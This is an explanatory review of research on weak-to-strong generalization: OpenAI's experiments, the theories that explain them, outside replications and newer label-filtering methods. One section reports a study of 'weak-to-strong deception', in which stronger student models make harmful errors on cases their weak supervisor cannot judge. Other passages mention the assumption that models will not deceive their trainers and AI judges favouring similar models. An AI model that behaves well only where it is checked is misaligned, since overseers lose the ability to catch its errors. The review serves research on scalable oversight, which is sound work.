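One limit of the experiment is that future models may copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than today's models copy a small model's. To see what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers added a sentence to every question saying whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. Average PGR with plain training fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to about 0.05, though some tasks still showed a real gain.

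This is an extreme test, because a future model would have to work out a supervisor's opinion for itself. But it shows that the headline figure depends on how easily the student can predict the supervisor's errors. In a simpler experiment that also showed this, the researchers gave students labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students became much more accurate than the labels when the errors were random, but only slightly more accurate when they could reproduce the errors exactly. People's errors are often systematic, so the accuracy of human labels would not be enough to predict how well a model could learn from them.

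The other gap is that today's models have already read about the test tasks, probably including questions much like the ones in the science dataset. To rule this out, the researchers ran a test with images. Their weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and their students used DINO models, which had learned from unlabelled pictures. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet scored 56.6%. The two students scored 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, which gives PGRs of 58% and 42%. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore occur when a model has never seen an answer to the task. But people easily recognise objects in photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge beyond human ability.

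Burns and colleagues also list assumptions behind their wider plan, which is to align a model that can do alignment research and then have it help align stronger ones. They assume, for example, that base models will not have long-term goals or deceive their trainers, and that what the student learns will hold up when another model is trained against it. They tested neither assumption. One check they propose is repeating the work with primary-school children as the weak supervisors, which would at least replace a small model's errors with human ones.

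### What came with the paper

In its announcement, OpenAI offered other researchers open-source code and a grants programme. The code reimplements the language experiments for yes-or-no classification, including the confidence loss, and has a separate directory for the AlexNet and DINO experiment. In the introductory README file, Burns and colleagues warn that the code "is not well tested" and does not use the paper's exact settings. They say it gives qualitatively similar results when the two models differ greatly in size and the user averages over several runs.

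| Material | Status when the paper came out |
|---|---|
| Language experiments | Simplified code, with expected results for two datasets |
| Language datasets | Public, with a full list of sources |
| Vision experiment | Code, using public models and images |
| Chess experiment | Public puzzles and a written description, outside the scope of the classification and vision code |
| GPT-4-family base models | Not among the materials OpenAI offered |
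| ChatGPT preference data | Proprietary |

Burns and colleagues also withheld some smaller details. They replaced the names of the language datasets with numbers in their plots "for confidentiality", so a reader cannot look up the result for a particular dataset. They gave the models' sizes only as fractions of the computing used for GPT-4. To place its own models on OpenAI's graph, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI had to guess that GPT-4 had about two trillion parameters.

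The beginner's guide *Getting started with AI alignment research* explains how to run the released code cheaply on one rented graphics card, after changing a line that no longer works with newer software. In the guide's example, the public GPT-2 model scored 65.0% and the larger GPT-2-medium scored 69.9% when each trained on correct labels. GPT-2-medium scored 65.5% when it trained on GPT-2's labels, which is a PGR of about 10%. A fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on the same labels scored 65.2%, so the larger model gained almost nothing from its size. This is one run with two small models of similar size, and judging by the README, a clear result is least likely under those conditions. The run shows that the code works, but it is not evidence against the paper.

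### Which claims can an outsider test?

The most general claim, that a larger model can outperform the smaller one that labelled its training data, is also the easiest to check. Anyone can test it with two open-weight models and the listed datasets. Repeating the experiment that revealed the supervisor's opinion only requires adding one sentence to each question. For the vision experiment, outsiders can also try to reproduce the published figures, because the supervisor, students and images are all public.

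The claims about scale are harder to test. EleutherAI used a student with 8 billion parameters and a supervisor with 0.5 billion. By its rule of thumb that training compute grows with the square of a model's size, the student took about 256 times as much compute to train. Covering OpenAI's full range would require a student roughly 3,000 times larger than its supervisor. This range matters most for testing the confidence loss, which helped greatly only when the gap between student and supervisor was large. A small project that finds little benefit, as EleutherAI did, therefore does not contradict the 80% figure. A large benefit with other models would support the method but would not confirm the figure.

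Outsiders can also run only a similar experiment on chess, not the same one. The puzzles are public, but the GPT-4 family had trained on games by players rated 1800 or higher, and the experiment presented each puzzle in the same format as those games, as the list of moves leading up to it. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses open-weight Qwen3 models as students and gives them a list of the pieces on the board instead. If PGR differed in such an experiment, the cause might be the method, the format or how much chess the models already knew. Reward modelling has the same problem. An outsider can run the experiment on a public set of human preferences, but a PGR of 40% there would not show that OpenAI's 10% was wrong, because some preferences may be easier to learn than others.

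Outsiders can't check the 10% figure without OpenAI's data, or GPT-4's scores without its models. They also can't find out how many of the test questions GPT-4 had already seen in some form. Burns and colleagues say this exposure may make their results too optimistic. OpenAI could search its training data for these questions, but even OpenAI cannot yet test whether the results carry over to people supervising a superhuman model.

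## Why can a strong model outperform the weak model that taught it?

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels draw out what the strong model already knows, but this does not explain why the strong model doesn't also copy all of the weak model's mistakes. Theorists outside OpenAI, most of them at universities, have since found several conditions under which some of those mistakes do not carry over. Each depends on assumptions that a real language model may not meet.

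### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), researchers at MIT and Northwestern University, start *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with a very crude teacher. The teacher is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. They ask how a student trained only on these labels could do better than the rule.

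A student that only counts words could copy the rule exactly by giving weight to those two words. It would then repeat the rule's errors and have to guess on the unlabelled reviews. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a public model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. A review and its paraphrase get similar numbers, so the classifier usually gives them the same label. If the rule mislabels a review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly, copying the mistake would usually make the classifier mislabel the paraphrases too.

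The argument requires wrongly labelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues call this property expansion and measure it with a number, c. If c is 0.5, a group containing 60% of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than 30% of the wrongly labelled ones. For examples that share the same true label, their result is:

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + r

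Here α is the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half, and D is how often the student disagrees with the teacher. The penalty r grows when the student gives different labels to neighbouring examples. If c is large, the middle term is negative and the student's error rate can fall below the teacher's.

On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, c was about 0.85, and the student disagreed with the rule on 12% of reviews. Without the penalty, the formula gives 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.27), or about 9%. A tighter version gives 5%, and the student's actual error was 4% in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and c was only about 0.50. The formula gives about 37%, which is higher than the rule's own error and so doesn't guarantee any improvement. The student did slightly worse than the rule, with an error of 35%.

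The student also learned to classify reviews that the rule had left unlabelled. Among these, it misclassified 16% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The theory separated success from failure here, but only in two cases from one dataset. Checking every group for expansion would take too much computation, so the researchers used a heuristic to search for the worst group and may have missed it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on their theorem and traces expansion to "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the weak model can use and a hard one that only the strong model can. The weak model uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the strong model learns the hard pattern from the labeled examples.

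### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

A simpler result applies to tasks where the answer is a number, such as a molecule's solubility. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure error as the average squared difference from the true answer. They measure disagreement the same way, as the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions. The researchers, at Stanford and Microsoft Research, prove that:

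student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. All three numbers are squared differences, so 0.20 does not mean the teacher is wrong 20% of the time.

The proof assumes that the student finds the closest possible match to the teacher. It also assumes that the set of functions the student can learn contains the true function and is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. A model that learns only a new final layer on top of fixed features meets the convexity condition, but a network that adjusts all its weights generally does not.

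The functions the student can learn are like points on a floor, and the truth is one of them. The teacher is above the floor because the student's features can't reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the floor, directly below the teacher. The teacher, student and truth then form a right triangle. Errors here are squared distances, so by Pythagoras's theorem the teacher's error (0.20) equals the student's disagreement with the teacher (0.05) plus the student's error (0.15). If the floor has an edge and the student ends up there, its error can be even lower than 0.15.

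A student that can reproduce all of its teacher's mistakes never disagrees with the teacher and so does not outperform it. This fits the OpenAI experiment in which PGR fell almost to zero when each question included the supervisor's opinion.

Disagreement with the teacher is a good sign only if the student has the better features. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the student and teacher, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. When pretraining data was scarce, the smaller network learned better features than the larger one.

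The result also weakens quickly if the student can't quite learn the true function. Suppose the best function it could learn has an error of 0.01. The proven limit on the student's error then rises by at least 0.02 + 2√(0.01 × 0.20), or about 0.11. In the example above, that would raise the limit from 0.15 to about 0.26, which is higher than the teacher's error.

On simulated data, the gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement. The match was looser on real data. Charikar and colleagues tested eight teachers on each of three sets of molecules, and in all 24 cases the student's average error was higher than the teacher's error minus the disagreement. For some teachers this difference was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The researchers attribute this to the error terms that their second theorem allows. Using the formula to choose between students still identified the best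 one on two of the three datasets.

OpenAI's language experiments involved yes-or-no answers, which the original theorem doesn't cover. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), Mulgund (University of Illinois Chicago) and Pabbaraju (Stanford) extend the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks. They also relax the convexity assumption by considering mixtures of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

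### Why different features help

Charikar's theorem takes the teacher's mistakes as given. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a common cause of mistakes, training the teacher on a limited number of noisy labels. They assume that both models have good enough features for the task, so the teacher is not fundamentally incapable of it. The researchers are at New York University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Princeton.

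Their example is identifying a car's make from a photograph. The teacher might use the shape of the body, which takes many features to describe, while the student uses the logo, which takes few. Noise in the teacher's training labels causes it to learn some wrong associations between body shapes and makes. The resulting errors are almost unrelated to logos, so they affect the student's training like random noise, which averages out over many examples.

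Let d_w be the number of independent features the teacher uses and d_s the number the student uses. Let d_o measure the overlap between the two sets, and let N be the number of examples the teacher labels for the student. The part of each model's error that comes from label noise is its variance, and in the simplest case:

student's variance ÷ teacher's variance = [d_o + (d_s ÷ N) × (d_w − d_o)] ÷ d_w

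In one simulation, the teacher used 200 features, the student used 100, and they shared 10. With 1,000 weak labels, the student would have (10 + 0.1 × 190) ÷ 200, or 14.5%, of the teacher's variance. If they shared 90 features, it would have 50.5%. Extra weak labels reduce only the noise in the features the two models don't share, so the student always keeps the noise in the shared features, which is 5% of the teacher's variance in the first case and 45% in the second.

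This agrees with Charikar's result. With unlimited weak labels, only the noise in features the student lacks disappears, and those features are also where the two models disagree.

In the simulations, the student could fail to outperform its teacher when label noise was low, because there was little variance to remove. Dong and colleagues also trained the strong model directly on the few correct labels that the teacher had used, a comparison that PGR leaves out. This direct training beat weak-to-strong training when the overlap was 90. When the overlap was 10, weak-to-strong training did better at first, but direct training overtook it once there were enough correct labels. A developer who has the teacher's correct labels should therefore try training the strong model on them before using a weak teacher.

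### Mistakes the student memorises but doesn't repeat

Large networks can often fit their training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new examples, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) object that Lang and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this case, because it attributes the strong model's gain to its failure to fit the weak model's wrong labels.

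The researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, compare the student with the strong ceiling. They show that the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is approximately:

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² ÷ n

Here y lists the correct labels for the student's n training examples. P_w keeps the part of the labels that the teacher can express with its main features, so I − P_w keeps the part it can't. P_s then keeps whatever the student could have learned from that remaining part. The student falls short of its ceiling on patterns that it could have learned but its teacher couldn't.

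In a worked example, the teacher's error is 0.40. The student reproduces the teacher's training labels almost perfectly, yet its error on new examples is 0.16. The student fits part of the teacher's error with features that are essentially random noise, and these features barely affect its predictions for other examples.

The conflict with the earlier theories is smaller than it first appears. On new examples, the student and teacher in this case disagree by 0.24, exactly the difference between 0.40 and 0.16, so Charikar's formula still holds. Both that formula and Lang's bound concern disagreement across all possible examples, not just those used in training. Xue and colleagues add an account of which mistakes the student repeats, based on the features of both models.

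### Predicting the result without correct labels

A developer can't calculate PGR without known answers to the task. Xue and colleagues therefore remove the labels from their formula and measure only the size of P_s(I − P_w). This gives the worst case over all possible labels, and a developer can estimate it by running both models on unlabelled examples and recording their internal representations.

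They tested this measure in three settings:

| Student | Teachers | What the student trained |
|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small models | A new final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a model that represents texts as numbers | 22 other such models | A new final layer |
| Qwen-7B, a general language model | 28 smaller language models | All its weights |

In each setting, students with a lower score on the measure tended to make fewer errors, and the researchers describe the correlations as strong. The Qwen result is the most interesting because the correlation held even though training all the weights breaks the theory's assumption of fixed features. The number of internal values a model produces, a rough indicator of its size, predicted errors poorly for most teachers in that setting.

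These results do not show that the measure predicts the gain. The researchers correlated it with the student's final error, but a better teacher will usually produce a better student, so a measure of the teacher's quality alone could also correlate well with that error. A stronger test would compare teachers of equal accuracy and check whether the measure predicts which teachers' students improve most.

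The researchers also had to choose how to calculate the measure, including which features to count as the main ones. For Qwen-7B, they used activations from throughout the network after finding that the last layer gave worse results. Someone without correct labels could not choose by checking which version worked. Because the researchers kept the student fixed in each setting, their results are about choosing a teacher and do not show whether the measure works as students become more capable.

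### When the gain disappears

So far, the correctly labeled examples and the examples the teacher labels have come from the same mix of cases. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study what happens when the two mixes differ. All three are at New York University, and Dong also led the work on differing features.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that often accompanies the right answer without determining it. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to recognise the background rather than the animal. The theory assumes that the weak teacher mixes up animal and background more than the student does. Let p be the share of photographs with an unusual background in the teacher's labelled data, and q their share in the data the teacher labels for the student.

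If p and q are equal, the student always outperforms the teacher once it has enough weak labels. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink as (q − p)² grows, and it can disappear even with unlimited weak labels. With p at 10%, raising q from 20% to 40% makes (q − p)² nine times as large. Balancing the student's data but not the teacher's may therefore reduce the gain.

Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. Nobody has to identify the unusual photographs. The method consistently improved results on image benchmarks across ten pairs of models. Like OpenAI's confidence loss, it could also strengthen the student's confident mistakes.

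The same problem could easily arise when people supervise more capable systems. People can label the cases they understand, but the system also has to handle cases they don't, and the two sets of cases may differ in many ways.

The student also needs suitable knowledge before it is trained on the weak labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that pretraining makes it possible for the student to outperform its teacher. The authors work at Renmin University of China, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tongji University and the National University of Singapore.

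In this model, learning a concept means finding the right direction in a space with d dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, with a correlation of roughly 1/√d, or about 0.01 if d is 10,000. If the concept has no simple trend to follow and the number of examples is proportional to d, the student makes almost no progress even with correct labels, so it ends up worse than a weak supervisor whose direction is already partly correct.

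Pretraining can start the student close enough to the truth for weak labels to help. Within a certain region, training on weak labels pulls the student toward the truth as long as its distance from the truth is more than φ/μ, where φ is an upper bound on the bias in the weak labels and μ measures how strongly training pulls toward the truth. The student improves at first and then levels off because the labels are biased. The proof guarantees this only when the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the type of model, though in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees.

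Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Early versions failed to outperform their supervisors, but the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. A tendency to represent concepts as directions in the model's internal activity appeared along with this ability, but the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

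They call pretraining "the essential prerequisite", which is too strong as a general claim. They acknowledge that other theorists have shown a student without pretraining can outperform its teacher, for example because strong regularization discourages it from fitting its labels too closely. The claim is better supported for language models, where the evidence from saved copies applies directly.

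### Where the explanations conflict

All of these accounts attribute the gain to mistakes that the student doesn't carry over to new examples, but they appear to imply opposite choices of teacher. Dong's formula favours a teacher whose features overlap little with the student's, while the measure Xue and colleagues use favours one whose features cover everything the student could learn.

The two theories can both be right because they concern different kinds of mistake. If the teacher has the knowledge it needs but learned from noisy labels, different features help the noise average out. If the teacher can't represent part of the task at all, the student never learns that part from it, so broad coverage matters more. A real teacher probably makes both kinds of mistake, and nobody using either theory can know in advance which is more common.

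The theories also differ on whether the type of error matters. OpenAI's student models did better with random errors than with errors they could imitate. Charikar and colleagues point out that this distinction disappears in their setting, where any disagreement with its teacher moves the student toward the truth, but they accept that the type of disagreement may matter in yes-or-no tasks.

| Work | What its tests on real data examined | Models and data |
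|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Whether expansion predicts which labels the student corrects | SentenceBERT, film reviews |
| Charikar and colleagues | Whether the gain matches the disagreement | Models with up to 335 million parameters, on molecules, essays and French reviews |
| Dong and colleagues | Whether less overlap in features brings a larger gain | Image models estimating age from photographs, and image and sentiment classification |
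| Xue and colleagues | Whether a label-free measure tracks the student's error | Language models including Qwen-7B, and models of molecules |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the gain shrinks as the mix of cases changes | Ten pairs of models on benchmarks with spurious correlations |
| Yao and colleagues | Whether the gain depends on pretraining | Saved copies of Pythia and OLMo |

Only Xue and Yao tested their ideas on general-purpose language models, and neither used a student close to GPT-4 in scale. The teachers in all six were models or simple rules, so the tests provide little evidence about human mistakes.

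### What the theorists needed from OpenAI

No author of these six works was at OpenAI, and the proofs required no access to its models. The theorists mainly used OpenAI's result, which they set out to explain, and its definition of PGR. Charikar and colleagues also relied on OpenAI's published graphs of how often students agreed with their supervisors, which suggested that the team's result might extend to yes-or-no tasks.

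Some of the mathematics is much older. Lang's theorem generalises a 1998 result by Blum and Mitchell about two classifiers that train each other, and by 2006 researchers had reported student models outperforming their teachers. OpenAI showed that the effect occurs in large language models across many tasks, which gave theorists a reason to apply these ideas to AI oversight.

The theorists mostly used public models and data for their experiments. Charikar and colleagues wrote their own code and adapted the public code for MolBERT. They ran their simulations on a laptop in under two hours and their molecular tests on two small graphics cards in under six hours. Xue and colleagues later reused the molecular set-up, and Liu and colleagues adapted Dong's theory, so outside groups were soon building on one another's work. Lang and colleagues had more direct help from OpenAI, which partly funded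 their project through a grant. They also used GPT-4 to write some of the paraphrases for their test.

Open weights mattered most for the tests on language models. Xue and colleagues had to read the models' internal activations, and Yao and colleagues needed copies saved during pretraining. OpenAI offered neither for the GPT-4-family models in its experiment, so outsiders cannot check whether either theory explains the original results.

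## What did researchers outside OpenAI confirm, and what failed in their hands?

While theorists were explaining OpenAI's result, other outside groups replicated its basic effect. When they trained an open-weight language model on a smaller model's labels, the larger model nearly always became more accurate than its teacher. OpenAI's methods for increasing this gain have been less reliable, and the gain can disappear when the teacher labels material unlike anything in its training data.

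### The first replication

EleutherAI ran the most direct test in 2024. Its interpretability team used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to teach Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used 25 datasets, including OpenAI's 22 language datasets, a second version of one of those, and two others. On four of the 25, the teacher, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

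EleutherAI changed parts of OpenAI's procedure. It scored models by how reliably they ranked right answers above wrong ones, whereas OpenAI counted correct answers, so their PGR figures aren't directly comparable. EleutherAI's default training also included OpenAI's confidence loss, which rewards the student for being sure of its own answers.

The team then tried to increase the gain. They twice had the trained student relabel its training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They skipped examples on which the student was already confident. They also fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and used the classifiers to predict answers directly, to replace the weak labels, or to discard the 10% of labels that looked most suspicious. None of this helped consistently, and the classifiers did very badly on some datasets.

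EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training might already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Some later methods have beaten ordinary training, but the most successful use correct labels from another source, which EleutherAI chose not to use.

### The confidence loss in other hands

Only the confidence loss showed some promise. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI found that the average improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.135). If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The two figures are compatible if the loss usually helps a little and occasionally hurts by a larger amount.

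More evidence comes from papers promoting other methods, because these usually compare the new method with OpenAI's. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used OpenAI's released code to train Alibaba's Qwen-14B on labels from two smaller models. (Hao Lang, the first author, is not the Lang who worked on the theory of expansion.) *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested the loss on text and images.

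| Test | Students | Comparisons in which the confidence loss beat plain training |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B | 16 of 21 |
| Hao Lang and colleagues | Qwen-14B | 4 of 6 |
| Jeon and colleagues, text | Five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters | 1 of 7 |
| Jeon and colleagues, images | DINO ViT-B/8 | 3 of 4 |

The drops in accuracy that Jeon and colleagues found on text tasks were all smaller than 0.6 percentage points, and those tasks had more than two possible answers, which doesn't suit a method designed for yes-or-no questions. The worst single result is from Hao Lang and colleagues. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the method lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the teacher's 64.9%.

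OpenAI got its best results with the loss using a much larger gap in model size, but the loss does not reliably improve results at the scale where outsiders can work.

Bootstrapping, which passes labels up through models of increasing size, has an equally mixed record. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, it did worse than plain training in six of the seven text comparisons but helped on three of the four image datasets. OpenAI had found it useful mainly on chess. *Trust Functions* partly checked this with a chain of Qwen3 models solving chess puzzles. Passing plain labels up the chain raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.0% to 30.1%, but the 14-billion-parameter model's only from 38.1% to 39.1%.

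Careful tuning doesn't seem to fix the older methods either. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days improving four of the most promising ones on small open-weight models and recovered 23% of the gap.

### Teachers that resemble their students

Burns and colleagues left open why the gain varies so much between tasks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student gains more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own, which could explain the variation. The team, mainly at research institutes in Tübingen and at IIIT Hyderabad, followed EleutherAI's set-up.

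They first needed a measure of similarity. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

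Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 of OpenAI's tasks, for 180 runs. The more similar a teacher was to its untrained student, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85.

That figure overstates the role of similarity. The researchers measured improvement from the student's accuracy before training, and a teacher that is much more accurate than the student will differ from it more and also have more to teach it. Once they controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35. This is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it would explain only about an eighth of the remaining variation. The evidence is also only correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

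The result agrees with the theory that a student benefits when it and its teacher rely on different features. It also complicates OpenAI's explanation that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has. On questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that it must have learned those answers from the teacher. Some may be luck, since a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by chance and different training runs make different mistakes. Training a second ceiling model with a different random seed would show how often that happens.

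The same team examined 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared each model with others of roughly equal accuracy from different developers, so having the same developer does not explain the trend. Question difficulty explained little of it, and using a different model architecture did not seem to reduce the similarity. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

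If this continues, AI students may learn less from AI teachers. But the main comparison was between models of similar ability, so it doesn't directly show that weak teachers and strong students are growing more alike. It also didn't include human teachers. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image models trained on more data began to make more human-like mistakes, which would be unwelcome if it extends to language models.

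Similarity between models also affects how AI judges grade, so it matters for debate and RLAIF. Nine judge models graded answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers, and every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

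### Teachers labelling unfamiliar material

According to Liu and colleagues' theory, the gain tends to shrink when the mix of cases the teacher labels differs from the mix it learned from. Jeon and colleagues, mostly at EPFL in Switzerland and Seoul National University, tested the effect of unfamiliar material more broadly. They give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

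They repeated OpenAI's image experiment with damaged pictures. The teacher, AlexNet, had been trained on clear photographs. It then labeled photographs from ImageNet-C, a public collection with 19 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and frost. They trained the student, a DINO model, on those labels and tested it on pictures with the same damage. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds.

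The count of 11 is an average over two versions of the experiment that gave quite different results. When the researchers used AlexNet as its developers had released it, the student did worse on six kinds of damage. When they retrained AlexNet's final layer, PGR was negative on 14. (One of the 14 is fog, where the published accuracies show a small gain, so the true number may be 13.)

Where the student scored below the teacher, the gap was small. The largest in the second version was on glass blur, where the student scored 7.8% and the teacher 9.6%. The student's small gains matter more. In the first version, PGR was 74% on clear photographs but below 10% on 16 of the 19 kinds of damage. Some of these tests gave the student little chance. AlexNet was right on only about 4% of pictures with impulse noise, so nearly every label it gave the student was wrong. With correct labels the student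 could have reached 37%, so the pictures were not too damaged for it to learn from.

Less artificial changes had a similar effect. The researchers used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. The teacher averaged 45.6% across the three and the student averaged 46.8%.

On text, plain weak-to-strong training still beat the teacher in all five tests with unfamiliar material, which used product reviews by new customers and a switch from Indian to American medical exams. Jeon and colleagues write in their abstract that weak-to-strong training "fails under distribution shifts", which is fair for their image results but too broad for their text results.

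They also used the weak preference labels to train a model that writes responses, which Burns and colleagues had not done. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled which of two responses was less harmful, and a student with 7 billion parameters trained on those labels. When GPT-4o compared responses, the win rate was 59.8% for the weak model, 61.5% for the student and 67.0% for a student trained on human preferences. That is a PGR of about 23%. OpenAI's PGR for reward models was 10%, but the two figures are not comparable because the data and the measure were different.

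### Mistakes where the teacher can't see them

A student model can outperform its teacher on average and still make mistakes where they do the most harm. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a student would behave well on cases its teacher understands and badly on cases the teacher doesn't, a pattern they call weak-to-strong deception. They worked at Renmin University of China and the Chinese technology company Tencent, and they published their code.

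They gave the student two goals that pull against each other. A weak model taught it to prefer harmless responses, while a second source of training either rewarded harmful choices directly or taught it to prefer helpful responses, which are sometimes harmful. Some loss of harmlessness was inevitable, and the researchers wanted to know where it would fall. Their measure, the deception score, is:

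deception score = harmful errors on cases that only the strong model knows ÷ all harmful errors caused by the second goal

An error counts only if a student trained on harmlessness alone avoided it. A case is "known" to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model gives the right answer a probability above 75%. If the second goal causes 100 new errors and 40 of them are on cases known to the strong model but not the weak one, the score is 40%.

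Yang and colleagues found such errors in nearly every experiment, with models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. The score rose as the gap between teacher and student grew. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the score somewhat.

"Deception" may be too strong a word for this. When the teacher is unsure, its labels are close to 50% and have little influence on the student's answer, so even a slight influence from another goal can decide the outcome. This would produce the observed errors even if the student had no tendency to hide them. The score may also rise simply because a wider gap in ability leaves more cases that only the strong model knows, so more errors would fall among those cases even if errors were spread at random. The score is therefore informative only when compared with the share of all cases that only the strong model knows.

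These errors are a practical worry whether or not they are intentional, because a supervisor that checks only the cases it understands would miss them. Hao Lang and colleagues accept the finding and list it as a reason their own method might fail with more capable models, but they didn't test it.

### New methods and what they require

Much of the outside work since 2024 proposes ways to get more from weak labels, commonly by using only some of them.

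Hao Lang and colleagues train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is at least 80%, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the teacher's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. Training the student to make this estimate requires correct answers, which came from ARC, a separate set of science questions.

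The method beat plain training in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but it beat the best rival method by only 0.1 to 2.4 points. Part of the gain did not depend on choosing between labels. Training the student on the ARC material while letting it learn from every weak label, as usual, still produced about three quarters of the improvement on one dataset, two thirds on another and a third on the last.

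The student's ability to tell known from unknown questions also generalized less well than the researchers claim. After training on ARC, it scored 89 (guessing gives 50) on another science set but 48 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. This matters because a supervisor would most need the method for hard problems in a new subject.

The same three researchers had earlier combined weak-to-strong training with debate, two lines of research that otherwise developed separately. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model argues about a question, and the weak supervisor uses the arguments as extra context when learning to label. This setup matches the likely situation of a human supervisor, who would also have the stronger model's help.

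Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, trains a student with several teachers. It starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each one while training the student. The most accurate teacher usually ended up with the most weight, although RAVEN used no correct labels from the new material. On images, PGR rose from 10.4% with a simple average of three teachers to 16.1%, which they report as a 55% improvement. Accuracy rose by about two points.

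*Trust Functions*, by three researchers at Johns Hopkins University, describes a filter for the teacher's labels. A small network takes the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. The network learns from correct labels on a related dataset, so a developer needs some reliable answers first. The filter transferred well between multiple-choice exams, but did worse when the task format changed, for example from exams to chess.

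| Method | Teacher and student | Task | Plain weak labels | New method | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student chooses (Hao Lang and colleagues) | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | Science questions | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Student chooses (Hao Lang and colleagues) | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | Yes-or-no reading questions | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| RAVEN (Jeon and colleagues) | Three Qwen2.5-0.5B models, Qwen2.5-7B | Reviews by new customers | 67.7% | 70.2% | 70.8% |
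| Label filter (*Trust Functions*) | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | Five sets of knowledge questions | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
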